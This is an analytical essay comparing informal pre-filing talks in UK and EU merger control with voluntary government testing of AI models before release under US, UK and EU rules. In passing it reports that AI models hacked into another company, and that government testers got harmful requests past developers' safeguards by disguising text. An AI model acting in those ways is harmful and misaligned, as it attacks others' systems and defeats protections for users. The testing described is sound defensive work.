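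On 13 February 2025, the CMA's chief executive, Sarah Cardell, announced the plan to shorten pre-filing talks from an average of 65 working days to 40. The government published its draft strategic guidance for the CMA the same day, according to Solicitors Journal's *How new reforms and the Mergers Charter aim to speed up*. The target applies to cases in which the CMA received a draft filing on or after 20 June 2025.

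Under the CMA's guidance, the 40 days start once the case team is satisfied that the companies' draft answers every applicable question and includes all the supporting documents and contact details for customers and competitors. The companies must normally also agree to let the CMA announce the case and contact these firms. Making first contact or sending a first draft does not start the count. The count ends when the CMA opens its formal investigation, after confirming that the filing is complete or that it has enough information to begin. Phase 1 then has its own statutory limit of 40 working days.

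The target does not bind the CMA, which says only that it expects to meet the target "in most cases". Companies can opt out, for instance to keep pace with a review in another country or to allow more time for remedy talks. The CMA can also withdraw the target if companies repeatedly miss deadlines or leave out important information. It excludes such cases from its results but promises to disclose them after the Phase 1 decision.

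The reform has also made the talks more visible. The CMA now typically opens a public web page and invites comments when the count starts, so customers and competitors can respond weeks before the formal review. In the EU, they usually have to wait for the filing.

### The first year's results

*UK merger control* (O'Carroll, 2026), a presentation by a senior CMA official, reported that the CMA had met the target in every case where it applied. Companies opted out twice, and the CMA withdrew the target once. The talks averaged 39 working days in the cases that counted toward the target, compared with 71 for all cases in the previous financial year.

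These two averages cover different groups of cases, however. The 39-day figure leaves out the three excluded cases and every case with a draft from before 20 June 2025. Across all cases, the average fell by 20%, from 71 to 57 days.

| Financial year | Talks (average working days) | Phase 1 (average working days) | Phase 1 decisions | Complex cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015/16 | 34 | 34 | 62 | 24 |
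| 2017/18 | 28 | 34 | 63 | 30 |
| 2019/20 | 37 | 37 | 62 | 18 |
| 2020/21 | 57 | 35 | 38 | 19 |
| 2022/23 | 71 | 38 | 43 | 31 |
| 2023/24 | 65 | 38 | 54 | 32 |
| 2024/25 | 71 | 36 | 41 | 20 |
| 2025/26 | 57 | 29 | 32 | 7 |

Complex cases are those that reached a case review meeting, which the CMA holds when a merger raises more serious concerns. Some of these meetings took place in a different year from the decision.

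The informal stage averaged 40 days or less in every year from 2015/16 to 2019/20, so the CMA's new 40-day target is ambitious only compared with the years since.

The 39-day average is also very close to the 40-day target. Since no case took longer than 40 days, nearly all of them must have taken almost that long. Officials may plan their work around the target. But the CMA says it will open the formal investigation as soon as it has enough information, and some easy mergers should reach that point well before day 40.

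The CMA does not seem to have met the target by moving work into the formal review, because Phase 1 became shorter too. Across all cases, the talks and Phase 1 together fell from about 107 working days to 86. Part of the drop came from a second non-binding target, to clear straightforward mergers within 25 working days of the start of Phase 1. The CMA now writes shorter decisions in these cases.

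Easier cases may explain some of the improvement. Complex cases fell from about half of Phase 1 decisions in 2024/25 to under a quarter in 2025/26, and officials had fewer cases overall. But the mix of cases cannot explain everything, because about half of the cases were also complex in 2017/18, when the talks averaged only 28 days.

The timing also makes it hard to credit the target alone for shorter talks. The law firm Macfarlanes wrote in *CMA follows through on 4Ps promises with proposed amendments to mergers guidance* that talks had already become shorter in the months before the target took effect. The CMA was under political pressure by then. Dubowitz and Pritchard (2026), an economist and a competition lawyer, call the government's "reset" of the authority in January 2025 unprecedented, and describe a view among UK competition lawyers that the CMA has fundamentally changed its policy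 and choice of cases. The target may have mattered partly because officials knew that ministers wanted faster reviews.

Law firms disagree about how much has changed in practice. Weil's *The CMA's 4Ps mergers reform* reports better contact with case teams and early signs of faster reviews. Davis Polk's *CMA merger control* says reviews are still moving relatively slowly.

### Whether work moved to before the count

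The UK target creates a new informal stage before the timed one. No target applies while the companies prepare their draft and the case team decides whether to accept it. Lawyers raised this concern before the CMA finalised its guidance. In the CMA's *Summary of responses to the consultation* (2025), some respondents warned that a "phase zero" or "pre-prenotification" period could make the whole process longer. Weil also feared that the CMA would gather most of its information before the 40 days began.

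A few respondents asked the CMA to set a time limit for checking drafts. It declined, saying that case teams already gave feedback readily and took a pragmatic approach. It also defended the demand for complete drafts. In earlier cases, companies had handed over internal documents in stages, and officials had sometimes found new concerns in the late documents that they then had to investigate. Asking for everything at the start could save time overall, even if the first draft takes longer.

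Early experience was mixed. In August 2025, the law firm Freshfields said in its response, *Consultation on draft revised Guidance on the CMA's Jurisdiction and Procedure* (2025), that the CMA had been transparent and had not asked for unreasonable amounts of information, but it worried that the standard might become stricter later. In its April 2026 review of the first year, *Mergers charter* (2026), the CMA acknowledged complaints that the stage before the count began could be time-consuming, with repeated and burdensome requests for information. The CMA promised to make its requirements clearer, but also blamed a small number of companies for sending documents late or reading its requests too narrowly.

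So some work takes place before the count starts, but the CMA has not published how much, or whether it has increased. This also makes the comparison with earlier years uncertain. Respondents to the consultation described a formal start to the talks as new. If the older averages ran from the first draft, however incomplete, part of the fall from 71 days to 39 comes from starting the count later. For example, if companies now need 15 working days to get a draft accepted, the real saving is 17 days rather than 32.

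The CMA could settle the question by publishing the average time from a company's request for a case team to the start of the 40 days. It already has the dates, because companies make that request on a standard form before they send a draft. Outsiders can make a rougher estimate by comparing a deal's announcement date with the date on the CMA's case page.

Even after the statutory clock has started, the CMA can reject a filing during Phase 1 if it suspects that information is false or misleading, or if the companies fail to supply required information. It did so once in the first year.

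### The EU's 2027 merger guidelines

On 7 December 2026 the Commission adopted new guidelines for mergers notified from 1 January 2027. They replace guidelines from 2004 and 2008 and put more emphasis on innovation and investment, according to *New EU merger rules target “killer acquisitions” and market power threats* (The Brussels Times, 2026). The guidelines cover how officials judge a merger's effects. They cannot change the deadlines or filing requirements, because the two regulations set those. Vestager's successor, Teresa Ribera, said of the draft in April that "we don't change the regulation", according to *European Commission to submit revised merger control guidelines for consultation* (Agence Europe, 2026).

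The legal test also stays the same. In *Competitiveness, resilience and sustainability at forefront of EU's draft merger guidelines*, an analysis of the April draft, the law firm Reed Smith expected the Commission to assess most deals broadly as before.

The guidelines could still lengthen some talks, because companies that want credit for a merger's benefits to innovation will need evidence, and DG Competition already advises them to present such claims before filing. The Commission has also introduced an "Innovation Shield" for mergers it considers unproblematic, which may shorten other talks.

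The filing date determines which guidelines apply. A company that began talks in early 2026 will come under the new guidelines unless it files by the end of December. According to the European Round Table for Industry, officials discourage filings in some months, including December.

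## How governments test AI models before release

As of December 2026, developers can release an AI model in the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union without government approval. The leading companies often let government testers try their most capable models first, and in the US and the UK they do this voluntarily. EU law requires them to send information to the Commission, but they don't have to wait for an answer before releasing a model.

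Public information about this testing is incomplete. The US government has published the executive order behind its current testing system but not the framework that puts the order into effect. Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from news reports that cite unnamed sources.

### The terms of Executive Order 14409

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave several departments 60 days to develop a way to measure AI models' cyber capabilities and to design a voluntary framework for examining the most capable models before release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the order as part of a shift in federal policy from AI safety, such as giving models human values, to AI security, such as protecting against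 cyberattacks.

A model whose cyber capabilities pass a threshold counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models qualify after consulting White House and other security officials. The benchmark is classified, and officials share its results with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", so a developer may have to ask the government whether its model is covered.

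The framework lets a developer consult the government on whether a model is covered while the model is still under development. If it is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together. These partners get the model early partly so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

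Under the order, the 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, though press reports often describe them as a review before public release. If a developer gave access to the government on 1 July, to partners on 31 July and to the public on 14 August, officials would have had the model for about six weeks before the public did.

Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer could offer one week. The order does not require officials to decide by the end of the period, and nothing happens automatically if they have not finished testing.

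SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Politico, reported that an earlier draft, which Trump had planned to sign in May, allowed much more time, asking for access up to 90 days before release. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, some industry officials had wanted to cut the 90 days to 14.

The order sets no time limit on the consultation that comes before the 30 days. Developers can start it at any point in a model's development, and the NSA director has no deadline for deciding whether the model is covered. The 60-day deadline applied only to setting up the system. The order also creates no legally enforceable rights, so a developer could not use it to sue over a slow answer. The unpublished framework may contain a time limit, but the journalists who have described it do not mention one.

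The order does not prevent a developer that tires of waiting from releasing its model. Under Section 3(c), nothing in Section 3 may be read as authorizing "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But this clause limits only what officials can do under Section 3, and Section 5 preserves the powers that other laws give government departments.

The government used one of those powers the same month to place export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took them off the market, according to Forlini (2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Developers know that officials can do this, so they have reason to cooperate with requests that are formally voluntary.

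### The unpublished framework

The framework was due on 1 August 2026. Two days later, a White House official said it had been ready by the deadline but would not disclose its contents or say when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, though the official said "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

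On 4 August, officials went through the framework with companies at the White House. Forlini lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic among the attendees, along with some smaller firms. The administration planned to give details only to companies taking part in the process, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that officials did not let the companies scan or photograph the document, leaving them to rely largely on memory.

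The fullest account of the contents is another article from the day of the meeting, Axios' *Scoop* (2026), based on people briefed on the talks. They described these terms:

- The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either. It excludes open models, whose weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) anyone can download.
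- During the 30-day review, the models stay in high-security environments, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who uses them.
- Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review, with no single office in charge.

The reported definition does not quite match the order, which defines a covered model only by its cyber capabilities. "National security risks" could include other dangers, such as help with biological weapons. An open model with strong cyber capabilities, meanwhile, could meet the order's threshold but fall outside the framework. Without the text, outsiders cannot tell whether officials changed the definition or the sources simplified it.

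Officials also reportedly encouraged companies to share models as close as possible to public release. If companies follow this advice, officials will have less time with early versions, and any consultation that requires them to see the model will probably start late. But companies hoped to learn early whether a model under development was likely to be covered, so that they could plan its release.

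The framework has no process for companies to publicly report incidents that models cause before release, according to Axios' September article. The omission drew attention because OpenAI had confirmed in July that its models had hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face. Anthropic then confirmed three similar incidents involving its own models.

The White House had not published the framework by 10 September, when CBS News reported on it. It was still unpublished on 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act, and in September the government handed over 132 pages of records. Gary Marcus, an AI commentator who saw the records, writes in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) that the framework has been only "very partly" revealed.

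The administration later declined to produce key documents, despite an agreement with the nonprofit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. As of early December, there appears to be no official public version.

### The request to stagger GPT-5.6

Officials and OpenAI worked together on the release of GPT-5.6 before the framework existed. On 24 June 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government wanted the model to go first to a short list of trusted partners. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. The request reportedly came out of conversations with two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy.

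By then, OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release for weeks, since before Anthropic withdrew its two models, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). On the day Altman told staff about the request, he also discussed GPT-5.6 with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

OpenAI began the limited preview on 26 June. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), the company had expected it might have to stagger the release, but had not expected the government to approve each customer and limit the launch to around 20 partners.

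Altman reportedly told staff that officials would be "approving access customer by customer". OpenAI's announcement, *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol*, describes the government's role more mildly. It confirms that the government asked for the limited preview, but describes the partners as a group "whose participation has been shared with the government". The public statements do not show whether OpenAI chose the customers itself and only informed officials, or needed their approval.

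OpenAI released GPT-5.6 widely on 9 July, roughly six weeks after it began previewing the model with the government. It had been doing so for about a month before the partners got the model, which is close to the order's 30 days. But the previews included meetings and demonstrations of what the model could do, and no public account gives the date when officials could first test it themselves, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the six weeks was testing.

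The company complied but wrote that this kind of government access should not "become the long-term default". It argued that the process kept the best tools from users, including people who work in cyber defence.

### CAISI and the White House

The order lets the NSA decide which models are covered, but a small centre in the Commerce Department did much of the government's earlier testing. That centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In August 2024, under its original name, the US AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that promised it access to major new models before and after release. The announcement did not commit the companies to a minimum number of days.

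In May 2026 the centre added agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated the two older ones, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The new agreements provide for evaluations before deployment.

All of this depends on the companies' consent and the administration's support. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that no law sets out the centre's responsibilities, which include managing these agreements and testing foreign models. On 25 June 2026, a House committee advanced a bill to establish the centre in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

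Government testers have sometimes published their findings. In November 2024 the American and British institutes issued a joint report on an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, four weeks after the model's release, and in December they issued another on OpenAI's o1. Both reports covered tests the institutes ran before release, and the institutes called their findings preliminary because they had limited time.

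In 2026, US officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government put the June order into effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. In August, members of Congress asked why the reports had stopped. The framework was complete by then, but CAISI had still not resumed publication in early November.

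By that time the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and no permanent leader. In April a new director lost the job within days, and the next resigned after a few months. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to an Associated Press story of 8 November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026).

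The story's main news was that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. It relied on two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

An earlier report makes the account more plausible. On 12 October, The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed the report, Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross about six months earlier to help manage the centre. White House involvement may therefore have begun in the spring, before the June order.

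Some critics fear that the White House could change or suppress test results to please technology companies. Others think that closer ties to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. The two former officials did not describe any altered findings, but outsiders would be unlikely to notice one because there have been no public reports since June.

### The UK institute and the dispute over access

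The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and tries to get around their safeguards. It relies on voluntary agreements with developers. AISI publishes some of its research and evaluations, and developers often summarise its results in the reports they issue with new models. There is no regular public record of when AISI receives each model or how long it has for testing.

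AISI's access also depends on the US government, because the leading developers are American. In September 2026 the Trump administration reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold models back from AISI. It reportedly withdrew the request in October.

According to Axios' account of its contents, the August framework left unclear which partners would get early access and whether any foreign government could be one of them. On 13 October, Conner still listed sharing models with foreign governments among the open questions.

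AISI could do little about such a request except try to persuade the companies and the US government. Once a model is on sale, the institute can test it like any other customer, but without the deeper access that developers sometimes give it. Without access before release, AISI would mainly lose the chance to report problems in time for the developer to fix them before the public is exposed.

### Fixes after early testing

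Developers have described several cases in which they fixed weaknesses that government testers had found. The clearest examples concern safeguards, which are the filters and training that stop a model from giving dangerous help.

In September 2025 Anthropic wrote that it had given CAISI and AISI early versions of the classifiers that screen its models' inputs and outputs. The testers found ways to get harmful requests past the classifiers, including by disguising the text. Anthropic fixed individual flaws and, after one type of attack, restructured part of the system.

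OpenAI described similar work the same month. AISI had begun testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025, before the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports, some of which led OpenAI to change its systems. Because the tests continued over several months, it is unclear how many of the changes came before each release.

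Testers with early access to an AI system can still miss security flaws. CAISI used early access to ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user, to learn how the system worked, and later found two security flaws in the released version. In some circumstances, an attacker could have combined them with another technique to take control of the computer systems the agent was using. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

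In June 2026, after export controls took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market, the government worked with the company to strengthen the models' security before they became available again, according to Forlini. OpenAI says it spent several weeks looking for weaknesses in GPT-5.6 and strengthening its protections, but it does not say which changes, if any, came from the government's comments.

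These accounts are good evidence that testers find real problems and that companies act on some of them. They are much weaker evidence of how often this happens, because most come from developers, who choose which cases to describe. Developers also have a sound reason to leave out details that would help an attacker.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts binding duties on developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ (ten trillion trillion) computing operations. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers followed a year later.

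A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model reaches the threshold or the developer learns that it will. Since developers plan large training runs in advance, the deadline can fall long before release. A company that learns on 1 March that a model will pass the threshold, and plans to release it on 1 September, must notify the Commission by 15 March.

That notification does not start a waiting period, and the developer may release the model without the Commission's approval once it has met its duties. These include testing the model, protecting it against theft, and assessing and reducing systemic risks. The developer must also keep technical documentation and provide it on demand to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

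The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets out how developers can meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signatories agree to send the AI Office several documents:

| Document | When the developer must send it |
|---|---|
| Safety framework, describing how the company will assess and limit risks | Within five business days of adopting it |
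| Model report, with the risk assessment, test results and safeguards for one model | By the time of release |
| First report on a serious incident | Within 2 to 15 days of learning of the model's involvement, depending on the harm |

A developer acting in good faith may send the AI Office its full model report up to 15 business days after the model's public release if it provides an interim report on time. Signatories must publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

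The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on the AI Act encourage developers of the most capable models to cooperate informally with the AI Office during training, partly so that they can release their models on time. The Commission sets no time limit for these contacts.

The Commission's strongest powers apply after release. It can evaluate a model itself, require the developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw the model from the EU market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer that expects objections may therefore want to settle them early, even though the law lets it release the model anyway.

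### The four systems compared

| System | Legal force | Start of the period | Length | Published dates | Published findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14409 and its framework | Voluntary, but other powers, such as export controls, remain available | Consultation can start at any time during development; access comes before release to trusted partners | No stated limit for consultation; up to 30 days for access | The order requires none | The order requires none, and the benchmark is classified |
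| Agreements with CAISI (now CAISSI) | Voluntary | When the developer gives access | No announced minimum or maximum | No regular record | Some reports from 2024; reports on model reviews paused in June 2026 |
| Agreements with the UK's AISI | Voluntary | When the developer gives access | No announced minimum or maximum | No regular record | Selected reports by AISI, and summaries by developers |
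| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The Act is binding; the Code is voluntary | Notification within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the model will reach it | No waiting period before release | The Act requires a public list of models with systemic risk, but no dates of informal contact | Developers' summaries, where the Code requires them |

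## Whether informal talks would hide AI review in the same way

No law sets a period for testing AI before release, so testers cannot shift work to before that period starts. The whole review is informal, and outsiders learn little beyond what developers and governments choose to publish. A mandatory system could make it more like merger control. If a law barred release for a short period and let testers decide when that period began, testers and developers would probably do much of the work beforehand, as the Commission and merging companies do.

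Nobody appears to have published a comparison between AI testing and the talks before a merger filing, though people have compared AI review with other kinds of regulation. According to Encode, an AI policy group, the White House adviser Kevin Hassett said that developers might have to wait until risky models had "been proven safe, just like an FDA drug". *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) compares AI testers with bank supervisors, who can both inspect a bank and order it to act. The merger comparison is therefore inferred from the rules and incentives of the two systems, and only a few AI releases are available to check it against.

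### The five conditions today

Merging companies put up with long talks mainly because they cannot legally complete a deal without clearance. AI developers need no clearance to release a model, but U.S. officials can deter releases by other means. After export controls took two Anthropic models off the market in June 2026, the company and the Commerce Department negotiated for eighteen days "outside of public view", according to a letter from five U.S. senators (2026). Developers that saw this happen may wait for officials to finish testing even though no law requires it.

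The Commission can also delay a merger by declaring the filing incomplete. AI testers have no such power, because the developer decides when to give them access. If the NSA is slow to decide whether the US framework covers a model, the developer can release it without waiting for an answer.

Like Commission officials, AI testers are often short of time, as the American and British institutes were in 2024. They therefore have good reason to want information sooner, and *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024) recommends that companies disclose early signs of dangerous capabilities as soon as they know of them. But a voluntary review has no official start that testers could postpone to gain time.

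AI testers who run out of time lose the chance to report a problem before the public can use the model. Unlike the Commission, they have no blocking power to lose. They can still test the model after release, and the government keeps its other powers.

Both sides benefit from confidentiality. Developers want to keep release dates and weaknesses from rivals, and testers do not want to publish working attacks. A developer may also want to advertise that a government has tested its model, but it can wait for a good result first.

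Of the reasons for informal merger talks, only the shortage of time and the benefits of confidentiality clearly apply to voluntary AI testing. Voluntary testing comes with no ban on release, although US export controls partly make up for that. It is hidden from the public because hardly anyone has to publish anything about it, which is a simpler reason than the one that hides merger talks.

### If testing became mandatory

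Several American proposals would make testing compulsory. Senator Mark Warner's bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, would require a developer to give the NSA access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. The law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* points out that the developer would not need approval or have to fix anything the NSA found.

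The 21 days would guarantee testers a minimum amount of time, whereas the deadlines in merger control limit how long officials may take. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) had already suggested such a minimum for industry standards or regulation. The 21 days would start at the handover of the model, and the bill does not let the NSA reject a handover as incomplete, so the NSA would have no easy way to delay the start.

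One clause in the bill could still encourage private talks. A developer that broke the 21-day rule would pay at least $100,000 for each day its model was on sale without security guidance from the NSA, and the bill sets no deadline for that guidance. A developer unsure whether its handover met the rule might ask for the guidance early, to have it before release.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that CAISI evaluate the most capable models before release, within a period set by law. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and if it missed the deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan (2026), in a commentary with the same title, objects that the requirement would be weakest when CAISI was busiest. She suggests giving overloaded testers a limited extension instead.

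OpenAI does not specify who would decide when CAISI had received everything it needed. If CAISI decided, a busy team could avoid missing deadlines by declaring each submission incomplete. Developers would then start sending drafts to find out what the team would accept.

*Certified Safe* (2024) comes closer to merger control because it describes a licensing system in which a board could refuse a developer's materials at each stage, starting before training. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would let the government block or deter dangerous releases, but its rules would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, from companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending. A developer could check for itself whether it meets these public thresholds, so it would have one less reason to approach officials privately.

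| Condition | Voluntary testing today | Warner's bill | OpenAI's proposal | A hold modelled on EU merger review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer needs clearance | No | No | No, only an evaluation | Yes |
| Testers decide when the submission is complete | No | No | Not specified | Yes |
| Time is short for the work | Often | Probably, at 21 days | Depends on the period | Depends on the period |
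| Running out of time favours the developer | Yes, though testers lose no legal power | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Both sides benefit from confidentiality | Yes | Yes | Less, because the developer must publish the findings | Yes |

A short hold modelled on EU merger review would meet all five conditions. None of the American proposals clearly meets all five, mainly because they leave out a completeness test or do not let officials refuse a release. But lawmakers could easily add a completeness test, and officials would have a sensible reason to ask for one, since they cannot test a model that does not run or comes without its safeguards.

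### An invented example

Suppose the law bars release for 30 days, but a thorough test takes 50. A developer first contacts the testers on day 0 and hands over a working model on day 10. Testing starts at once and finishes on day 60. If the hold ends before then, the developer may release the model.

| The 30 days start when | Hold | Testing done before the hold | Testing done by the end of the hold |
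|---|---|---|---|
| Testers accept the file | Day 30 to day 60 | 20 days | 50 of 50 days |
| The developer hands over the model | Day 10 to day 40 | None | 30 of 50 days |
| The developer first makes contact | Day 0 to day 30 | None | 20 of 50 days |

If the review clock starts only when testers accept the developer's file, they can wait until day 30 to accept it and still finish on time. The public record would then show a 30-day review that met its deadline, but not the ten days of talks and 20 days of testing that came before it. The developer could complain, but it would probably answer the testers' questions and wait, because they would still be judging its model.

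Starting the clock at handover removes this option, but the developer can then release the model with 40% of the testing unfinished. Before day 10, testers would try to learn as much as possible from documents, demonstrations or remote access. Lawmakers would have to specify whether remote access counts as a handover. A developer in a hurry might hand over an early version just to start the clock.

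Starting the 30 days at first contact gives testers the least time. It also rewards a developer for emailing months before it has a model to test, because the 30 days would then run out with nothing to examine. The Commission gave a similar reason in 2011 for refusing to rank competing mergers by the date of first contact.

The clock's starting point affects the release date only because the developer may go ahead when time runs out. If the developer had to wait for the testers to finish, the release would come on day 60 in all three cases. Khan's extension is a compromise between these two rules. If the clock started at handover, testers could ask on day 40 for 20 more days and give a reason. The review would still last 50 days, all of them on the record.

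Changes to the model complicate this. Suppose the testers find a serious weakness and the developer delivers a corrected version on day 35. If the clock started at handover and keeps running, the testers have five days to check the correction. If a new version restarts the clock, the release moves to day 65, which gives the developer a reason to put off fixing the weakness until after release. OpenAI wants clear thresholds for when a new version needs another evaluation, but testers would still have to judge whether a particular change was large enough.

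The figure of 50 days is also based on the assumption that everyone knows in advance what a thorough test includes. Rosenbacke and colleagues say that reviews of AI models can end only if someone defines them beforehand. Without a definition, testers could always find another question to ask, much as merger officials can always find another plausible market.

### Reasons to expect the merger pattern

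Talks can be long even when companies are legally free to go ahead. In the UK, the threat of a later investigation keeps merging companies in talks. American AI developers are in a similar position, because officials who are unhappy with a release can use export controls, and the developer will soon need their cooperation on its next model.

Like the Commission's rules, United States merger law encourages talks before filing but does not require them. According to the American chapter of the guide by Elliott and colleagues, companies with difficult deals use these talks to give officials more time and to avoid or narrow a "second request", the demand for information that opens an in-depth review. The same incentive could easily appear in AI testing if developers wanted to avoid a formal review.

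Secret criteria make AI developers more dependent on officials than merging companies are. A merging company can work out from its turnover whether it must notify a deal, but a developer has to ask whether its model passes the classified threshold. The companies in the Axios report wanted an answer during development, before any testing would begin.

AI testing also lacks the dates that researchers use to study mergers. Cook could measure the time from a deal's announcement to its filing, but developers often say little about a model until they release it, and the testing involves no filing. The nonprofit suing for the US framework alleged in its complaint that new models were "moving through the secret review process now" (Protect Democracy, 2026). An outsider could not have named those models or found out how long the review had taken.

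### Reasons to doubt it

Developers can still release at will, and competition gives them a strong reason to do so. A merger usually keeps most of its value if it closes a few months late, but an AI model can fall behind its rivals in that time. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that each laboratory can slow itself down but not the others, so one that pauses may lose its place. Governments feel this pressure too. The five senators warned that unpredictable restrictions could send customers to Chinese models, and reported that one Chinese laboratory's share price roughly doubled after Anthropic's models went offline.

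This pressure to release quickly probably means that informal AI talks can't last as long as merger talks. Difficult EU mergers waited ten months on average in 2025, and it is hard to imagine a leading model spending that long in private testing before release. But a developer in a hurry may also agree more quickly to whatever testers want, so even short talks could greatly influence the model.

Models also change during testing, whereas a merger usually stays much the same from the first draft to the decision. The UK's AISI found a way to get past all of GPT-5.5's safeguards against harmful cyber requests. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Testers who spend months on an early version may therefore learn little about the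 product customers get, so an early start is less useful to them than to merger officials, who can reuse most of what they learn.

The changes might also lengthen the talks. Each new version could bring another round of tests, just as each draft of a merger filing brings another round of questions. Which effect is larger depends on how much work testers can carry over from one version to the next, and nobody seems to have published figures on this.

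Developers also disclose some of the testing themselves, in reports called system cards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* rates its new models as "High" in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and reports that they could find vulnerabilities but failed to carry out complete attacks on hardened targets without human help. That is more than the public learns from a short-form merger decision. But the developer chooses what to include, and a card can describe the finished safeguards in detail without revealing when officials first saw the model or what they asked the company to change.

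The comparison fits the United States better than the UK or the EU, because American officials have secret criteria and have shown they are willing to use other powers. The UK's AISI can do little to a developer that ignores it. The EU's AI Office has strong powers, but it can use them after release, so it does not need to fit its work in beforehand.

### The value of testing that nobody sees

People benefit from a safer model whether or not they know who tested it. Anthropic and OpenAI have both fixed weaknesses that government testers reported privately. Some of these tests produce results quickly. AISI's experts took only six hours to develop a way past GPT-5.5's safeguards, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. So even a few days of early access can be useful, and a test that stops after 30 of 50 days can still have some value.

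Privacy may also be necessary for access, because developers that volunteer their models might stop if every early problem became public. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, supports having developers give CAISI their models a few weeks before release, so that the government can identify threats and prepare a response without needing the power to compel developers.

These are good reasons to test early and keep some of the results private, but weaker reasons to hide the dates, the rules or the fact that a test took place. An attacker learns nothing useful from the date a government received a model, at least after the model goes on sale.

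### What critics of the US framework want

Merger talks are confidential but follow public rules, whereas the US framework keeps both the talks and the rules hidden. On 9 September 2026, 28 organisations asked President Trump to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the letter, whose signatories included Public Citizen on the left and Americans for Prosperity on the right. The organisations accepted that the government might have to withhold some parts for security reasons, but wanted to see the standards, the requirements and how the process works.

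The letter also argued that secrecy favours large companies. Gold (2026) reports in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that officials had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of the discussions. Stan (2026) describes the companies that have read the rules as "the big ones" in *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret*. A company that knows the rules can plan its testing and launch dates around them, while a smaller competitor has to guess whether its next model will need a review.

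The charge is plausible, but nobody has yet shown that a smaller company delayed a model or lost customers because of the secrecy. The framework reportedly excludes open models, and a company whose models fall below the threshold has no review to prepare for. Early access may be the greater advantage. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the public and much of the industry also didn't know which trusted partners get the most powerful models first.

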